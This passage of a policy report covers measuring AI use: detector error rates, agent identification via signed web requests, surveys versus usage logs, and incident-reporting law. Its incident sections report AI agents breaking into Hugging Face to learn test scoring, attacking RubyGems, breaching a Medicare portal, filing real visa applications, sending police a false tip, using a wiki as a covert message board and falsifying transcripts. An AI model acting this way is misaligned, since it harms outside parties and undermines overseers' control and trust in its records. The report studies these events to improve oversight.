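of all the text. Suppose it catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If it flags 13% of a source, the true share is about 13.5%, so the errors hardly matter. If it flags 1%, the true share is zero, because false alarms alone explain the result. With no false alarms, the same 1% would mean that about 1.1% of the text was AI-written. The lower the reading, the more the conclusion depends on f.

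Measuring a very low false-alarm rate, f, takes a lot of human-written text. If a detector flags none of 100 old documents, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents with no false alarms. Most sources in the pilot had 100 or fewer documents from 2021, so their readings of 1% in 2026 could reflect either light AI use or none.

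Old documents are also an imperfect test, because official writing may have changed in style or subject since 2021. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rank Pangram as the best commercial detector, but note that few outsiders have tested it on Chinese. Paraphrasing can hide AI text, which would make the estimates too low.

Researchers can estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection from its overall wording, without judging individual documents. Liang and colleagues applied this method to peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text. The method is better suited to tracking trends than to accusing individual writers. Atkinson and O'Bryan similarly warn against confident claims about single documents, and want their results to guide interviews and searches of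 procurement records.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents leave traces when they visit websites, send messages and make payments. The company that runs an agent can see all of this activity, but a website's operator sees only what the agent does there. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to make agents' activity more visible: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies can design agents to record their actions automatically, which could make them easier to monitor than human workers. When people run agents on their own machines, no company runs the agents for them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that compute providers could help oversee large deployments of this kind.

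*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, roughly each chat session. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. The ID could include or link to the name of the company running the system, the system's safety documentation and any past incidents. If another instance created this one, the ID could also name that instance. Investigators could then trace 1,000 agents to the same source if they were all created by one agent that a user had told to run an influence campaign.

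An ID is useful only if nobody has altered it on the way, its stated author issued it, and it belongs to the agent instance presenting it. Cryptography can help check these conditions, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust the author. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly where agents spend money or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

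### Signed web requests

Websites traditionally recognise automated visitors by their internet address and a line of text naming the software, but anyone can copy the text, and cloud customers share addresses. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, identifies these visitors by digital signatures.

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
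2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time.
3. The website gets the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. The website can then recognise, limit or block all requests signed with keys from that address.

Meunier and Major (2026) explain in the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature shows only that someone with the right key signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorised the request. Signing is optional, and an operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. By default the signature covers only the website's domain, so someone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature on that website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo (2026),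 in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute.

Companies have adopted the method faster than the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has approved it. According to Rijo, Cloudflare has accepted signatures since July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore both sign requests. Google signs only some requests and calls its system experimental. Visa and Mastercard use the same foundation for payments by agents. The task force made the draft an official working document only in September 2026.

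None of this gives each instance its own ID. If an operator signs every request with the same key, a website can't tell one customer's agent from another's. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID" in November. It lets a website act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop standards for agent identity, but did not name its members.

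### The AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues, published in February 2026, shows that developers rarely documented such measures. It covers agents available by the end of 2025 and is still the latest edition on the index's website.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how the agent behaves on websites | 16 |
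| Published software name and internet addresses, so that websites can verify the agent | 7 |
| Traffic that resembles a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Stated policy that crawlers follow robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid | 6 |
| Watermarks in generated media | 3 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may identify themselves even if their documentation doesn't mention it. They also asked the developers for corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index leaves out in-house agents and those that do only one kind of work, such as coding. Its clearest finding for tracking is that nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A fault in one of these families could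 therefore affect many products, and it makes sense for a regulator to question their developers first.

### Anonymity and openness

Some developers argue that an agent acting for a person should not have to follow rules written for crawlers. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, says such assistants "work just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened to sue Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point about privacy, since people can read most websites without giving their names. But an agent can make thousands of visits in the time a person makes one, which gives website owners a good reason to ask which company runs it.

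A website can identify the company behind an agent without identifying the user. The privacy risk comes from permanent user IDs. If an agent sent the same ID to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a political party, the three could combine their records on that person. Using a different ID for each website would prevent this while still letting each site block a persistent abuser. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol meant to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users, according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026).

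Identification could also make the web less open. Operators must register their keys with Cloudflare before it treats their traffic as verified. If most websites admitted only verified agents, a few companies could decide which new agents, researchers and hobbyists can use the web. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this, because it sells tools for controlling and charging automated visitors. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to its customers' sites is now automated, though that figure includes much besides AI agents. Requiring identification for payments and account access, but not for reading public pages, would limit the loss of privacy and the power of the companies that verify agents.

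Identity checks on people who download open-weight models are harder to justify. Hugging Face could ask for names, but anyone who downloads a model can pass it to others, so the records would soon be incomplete. Many people also choose these models so they can process medical notes or company secrets without sending them to a developer. Better labels on modified models and products would help regulators trace faults without revealing who the users are or what they ask.

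## Surveys, and why they disagree with logs

Download counts, web traffic and usage logs contain no information about people who don't use AI. Finding out how many such people there are, and why they don't use it, requires a survey. Survey results vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares American surveys from the end of 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI, while in another, the firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

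### What only surveys can find

Survey respondents can name every chatbot they use, whichever company runs it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults report using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares total 116%, so some people must use more than one. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, mostly online and otherwise by telephone, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

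Surveys are also the main source on teenagers. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT logs covered only users over 18, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't show whether AI made them lonelier or lonelier people turned to AI.

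Some workers use AI without their employer's approval. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Survey respondents could only report use they knew about, so the 23% is probably an underestimate.

Surveys can also cover motives and expectations. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. On average, the executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees predicted a rise of 0.5%.

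### The main surveys

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks. Only about 10% responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied, but that was still roughly 117,000 businesses. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%.

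The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It also replaced technical examples such as "natural language processing" with everyday uses such as marketing and customer service.

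The new name might confuse some businesses, while the new examples might help others recognise AI they already use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports AI use of 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%. So either the changes had little effect on the total, or their effects cancelled out.

Short-term changes in this series can be misleading. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large companies using less AI. Under the broader wording, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

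In the European Union, national statistics offices ask businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight named AI technologies. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% did in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index quotes a much higher figure, 88% of organisations, from a 2025 survey in which the consultancy McKinsey asked people whether their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. In the survey's next edition, described in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said yes, and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Such organisations are a tiny minority of the world's businesses, so the 88% does not describe firms in general.

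| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers of every size | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms, to 1 November 2026 |
| Eurostat | EU businesses with at least 10 employees | Any of eight technologies, for any purpose | 20% of firms, 2025 |
| McKinsey | People at organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents, May–June 2026 |
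| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives at US firms | Any of seven kinds of technology | Firms with 78% of workers, November 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000–6,000 US adults under 65 | Generative AI "for your job" | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults | Ever using ChatGPT | 44% of adults, February 2026 |

Payment records can be used to check surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, who may be unusually keen on new software. Payment records also miss free tools and include unused subscriptions.

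### Firms or workers

Suppose 90 firms have 5 workers each, 10 firms have 1,000 workers each, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ

10,000 ÷ (450 + 10,000) ≈ 96%

of all workers. If a third of the workers in the large firms use AI themselves, then 32% of all workers do. Three surveys could report 10%, 32% and 96%, and all would be right.

The real economy is nearly as lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms also use AI more. Allen considers the surveys' differences in units and samples the most important reason they disagree.

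Differences in firm size can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way. Even a sample made up entirely of big firms would not have closed the gap. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must account for much of the difference.

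### What counts as use, and who answers

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to test the effect of asking firms only about their use of AI in production. In the EU, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production, because marketing, administration and accounting are more common uses. Early in 2025, about 7% of American firms said they used AI in production. If the European ratio held in the United States, about 34% would have been using it for some purpose.

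Even after the Census Bureau broadened its question, the result was only 17%. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference. A more likely explanation for the gap is that Eurostat lists specific technologies. A shopkeeper whose accounting software reads invoices automatically might say no to a general question about AI but yes to one about image recognition. The executives' survey that produced the 78% figure also used a list, which included robotics and autonomous vehicles. Its figure for large language models alone was 54%.

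Survey estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

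Some respondents know more than others, and some have reasons to exaggerate. Allen notes that 10–11% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they did not know whether they used AI. Executives should know more about their firm's plans, but may also feel pressure to present the firm as modern.

Recruitment can distort results even more. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 85% of 960 online participants had used ChatGPT, nearly twice Pew's share. The researchers advertised the study as "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. They also warn that some people on online recruitment sites use AI to complete surveys.

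Official surveys have a milder version of this problem. If 20% of firms use AI, and 12% of those firms respond compared with 9.5% of the others, the overall response rate is 10%. The survey's estimate of AI use would then be 24% instead of 20%. A larger sample with the same response rates would produce the same error. Statisticians can adjust for firms' size and industry, but not easily for their interest in AI.

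### Work and personal use in surveys and logs

Surveys and logs can both measure how much AI use is for work. In OpenAI's study, less than 30% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were related to work. In the Real-Time Population Survey that November, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 50% of adults under 65 used it outside work. If three-quarters of those adults have jobs, about 31 in every 100 use AI at work and 50 use it outside work. If people who use AI at work sent as many work messages, on average, as people who use it outside work sent non-work messages, 38% of messages would be for work.

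The two results are closer than they look, because OpenAI's study left out business accounts. If those accounts sent 13 work messages for every 100 messages from consumers, the work share in the logs would also be 38%. The survey better measures how many people use AI for work, since the logs omit non-users and count a person with several accounts as several people. The logs better measure how messages on one service divide between work and other uses, because few people could say how many messages they send.

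The disagreement is much larger for particular tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a US government database, and asked which they did and which they used AI for. The researchers then compared the distribution of AI use across 332 tasks with published data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlations were only 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

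Part of the reason is that logs count conversations. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task, C, as

C = ω × a × n,

where ω measures how much of that task people do, a is the share of it for which they use AI, and n is the number of chats needed each time. Suppose drafting reports makes up 10% of all work, people use AI for 20% of it, and each report takes one chat. Debugging makes up 2% of work, people use AI for half of it, and each bug takes ten chats. AI then helps with twice as many reports as bugs, but the logs contain five times as many chats about bugs.

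Bick and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how companies classify chats. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of use in the survey. The government database lists editing as a separate task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's editing belongs under drafting legal documents, but a classifier without information about the user's occupation will probably label it as editing.

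The survey has the opposite weakness, since workers could report editing only if it was among their ten tasks. When Bick and colleagues grouped the 332 tasks into 37 broader ones, the survey's correlations with the ChatGPT and Claude logs rose to 0.54. The logs also correlate weakly with one another, from 0.08 to 0.38, so the survey is not the only source of the discrepancy. Logs seem more reliable for identifying the activity, such as editing, and surveys for identifying the occupation and purpose it serves, so economists should be cautious about using logs to work out which occupations AI affects most.

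### Testing answers against records

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's descriptions of how they used chatbots with the chat histories they then donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent type of use. Participants underestimated how often they asked subjective personal questions and overestimated other uses. When they named one of these other uses among their top three, it was actually among their bottom three 40% of the time.

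With only 52 volunteers, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the general result matches research on older media. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* summarises a 2021 analysis of 106 comparisons, in which Parry and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between reported and recorded media use. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a similar result for AI, based on browsing histories. Asking whether someone has ever sought advice from AI is more reliable, because they need to remember only one occasion. The Gallup results should therefore be less affected by recall errors than a ranking of someone's most common uses.

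Businesses seem to predict their own use fairly well. Around the end of 2025, American firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the Census Bureau's figures for July 2026 were 21.5% and 21.8%. In a study reported by TechInformed, adoption was at first below earlier expectations and then above them, before the two came closer together in late 2025.

### Making firms report

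The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affects their employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the results for November 2025 to February 2026: 2.3% reported that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no change. These figures count firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cut one job has the same weight as one that cut 10,000.

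The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. New York took a smaller step in March 2025, when it began asking employers that file mass-layoff notices whether automation had contributed.

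The Census Bureau also plans to ask more about AI's economic effects and opened a further 30-day public consultation in September 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). Adding questions to an existing survey is cheaper than creating a new reporting duty, but at a response rate of about 10%, the survey would miss most of the businesses in its sample.

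Legally requiring companies to answer surveys would raise the response rate, but it wouldn't ensure that their answers were accurate. A company often cuts jobs for several reasons at once, and may blame AI to impress investors or not mention it to avoid bad publicity. If it hires fewer graduates instead, even its managers may not know how many it would have hired without AI.

It would be easier to verify facts such as how many employees have AI accounts, which AI products they use and how much the company spends on them. Requiring only firms with at least 250 employees to report these facts would cover more than half of American workers while exempting 99% of firms. Economists could then compare the answers with payroll records to see whether employment changed differently at firms that used more AI.

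## Incident reports

Surveys and usage logs describe how people ordinarily use AI, but rarely what happens afterwards. An incident report is a notice to an authority or a public database that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Joann Fabrics, an American retailer that filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. Scammers used AI to imitate its website and took payment for goods they never sent. The shoppers who lost money knew about the fraud, but a request for help with a shop's web page would have looked harmless in a developer's logs.

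A report can also explain why something went wrong. Chip-hours and conversation counts can't show that an agent went beyond its task, or which safeguard should have stopped it.

Outsiders learn of incidents mainly through public databases built from news stories and through notices that developers must by law send to authorities. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to tell each other privately about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement.

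### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors check each submission, and many of the sources are news stories. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

Harm may have risen by much more or much less than that. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures. The count gives a fake video the same weight as a death, and it over-represents prominent cases and those covered by English-language media. Editors also keep adding older incidents, so the totals for past years change.

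The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Both series are rising, but both depend on the press, so their agreement is only weak evidence that harm is rising too. The monitor files possible future harms separately, as hazards. One entry, OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), records a news story about officials' warnings, so a total that combined hazards and incidents would count warnings as well as events.

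In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. They may have had more failures or become better at noticing them.

News-based databases are weakest on in-house use, because journalists can't report what happens in a company's test environment until someone tells them.

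### Legal duties to report

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
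| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Nothing yet, as the duty starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Nothing yet, as the duty starts in January 2027 |

The triggers for reporting probably matter more than the deadlines. In the EU, a serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

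California's definition is also narrow. Fischer and Presta conclude that no "breakout", in which an agent escapes its intended limits and acts on outside systems, has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will require faster reports of essentially the same events, so their laws might not have covered the breakouts of 2026 either.

### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls the process "not optional" but names no penalty or means of enforcement. The Turkish news agency Anadolu also noted this omission in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan,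 2026).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting six days later. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The statement is therefore better understood as a political demand than as a regulation, although companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply.

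The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for incidents during training and testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or human oversight its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

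These definitions suit the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. They exclude cases where an agent's behaviour was caused mainly by an outsider's instructions, which helps investigators separate attacks on a model from failures of control. The guidance also fills part of a gap in the government's pre-release framework, which had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). But reports made through the new channels go to the agencies, and companies can choose not to make them.

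### Who knew about the incidents of 2026, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed or revealed it | When the authorities learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software | May | Researchers published an account | The EU's AI Office knew by September | 11 September |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 9 October |
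| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, about a month before it told the government | September | September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face investigated; OpenAI confirmed its agents' role | Before publication, according to the Commission | Late July |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October | By 9 October |

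In Anthropic's two cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed the incident. The May visa application went undetected for about four months, and Anthropic then told the State Department within about two weeks. Better monitoring would have saved months, while a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have saved only days. Identifiers for agents might also have saved months. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one online. If it had signed its web requests, the State Department might have traced the first application to Anthropic in May.

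In the Medicare case, however, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay by almost a month. OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A short provisional notice followed by a full report would solve the problem that early findings are often wrong, which gives companies some reason to wait.

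Accounts conflict on how EU officials learned about the Hugging Face incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 reported. But Commission officials told journalists on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before publication, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were better placed to know what the Commission had received, though Benifei may still have been right about members of parliament and national authorities. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* describes an earlier British report that called for the government to learn of new harms "not through the news".

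The dispute is hard to settle because the officials did not say when they were told. The same problem arose after OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but refused to say when the company had filed it. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Publishing the date of each report would expose no trade secrets and would let outsiders judge whether a company had reported "without undue delay".

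A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on the attack on RubyGems, a software service. The AI Office already knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. Oddly, a message board on a wiki did lead to a formal report. The law's unclear threshold or OpenAI's own choices may explain the difference.

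Like OpenAI, Google has been late to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). That total partly reflects how hard the company looked and what it chose to publish. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

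### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in described one or two agents trying to steal the answers to a test. In August METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An authority that relied on the early accounts would have misjudged both the scale of the incident and its likely cause.

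METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned remedies.

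The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The records were not fully trustworthy either, because OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. This supports the federal guidance's advice to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, since a company without them could unknowingly submit a false report.

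METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. It stands by its findings but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

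### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Aviation has separate systems for learning from near misses and for investigating accidents. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so staff can speak to it more freely. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that staff report to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

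The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has a legal right to examine wreckage and records, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar independent agency for AI, which would look for the root causes of significant incidents and recommend safety measures. Such an agency could decide for itself which period to examine.

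American medicine has a useful compromise on confidentiality. Hospitals can send their analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law keeps most of these analyses out of court. Patients who sue can still use their ordinary medical records. AI laws could likewise protect a company's candid account of what went wrong while still letting courts see the original logs.

Some features of these systems would be hard to copy. A confidential report from one of thousands of pilots reveals little about who wrote it, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of an unusual model could easily identify the company. An AI incident can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, as with the first visa application, which nobody noticed for months.

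*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) places frontier AI in the same "security-critical" category as civil nuclear power, aviation and sensitive biological research. It would make incident reporting compulsory, but only after deployment. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both happened during testing, so such a duty could miss them unless the law defined deployment very broadly.

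### Under-reporting, liability and overload

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. That figure can't be applied to AI, but it suggests that a small number of reports is not good evidence of safety. AI companies may fail to notice an incident, decide that it falls below the reporting threshold, or keep quiet to protect their reputation.

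Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to leave details out of incident reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor by setting out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. It is unclear how much liability companies face under current law. Fischer and Presta note that the main American anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself. But several senators want to impose civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Companies writing reports now therefore can't know which rules a court will later apply.

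According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the blog of the software company Emergent, the White House task force urged federal agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Even if the post is right, such limits would not stop lawsuits by victims or states. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it. The aviation rule seems a better model because it protects prompt reports of near misses and unintentional violations, but not reports of accidents.

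If these protections work, the authorities may receive more reports than they can read. If six developers each reported 20 near misses a week, the authorities would receive 6,240 reports a year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take about 25,000 hours, the work of about 14 full-time staff, or roughly a third of the EU AI Office's safety team.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. One sensible approach would be to require immediate notice of serious or continuing incidents and accept near misses on a short standard form. Software could then group similar near misses so that officials could investigate patterns instead of reading every report in full. From January 2027, a single incident could require reports to the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The authorities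 should also agree on a common form, because it would be harder to recognize the same event in four differently worded accounts.
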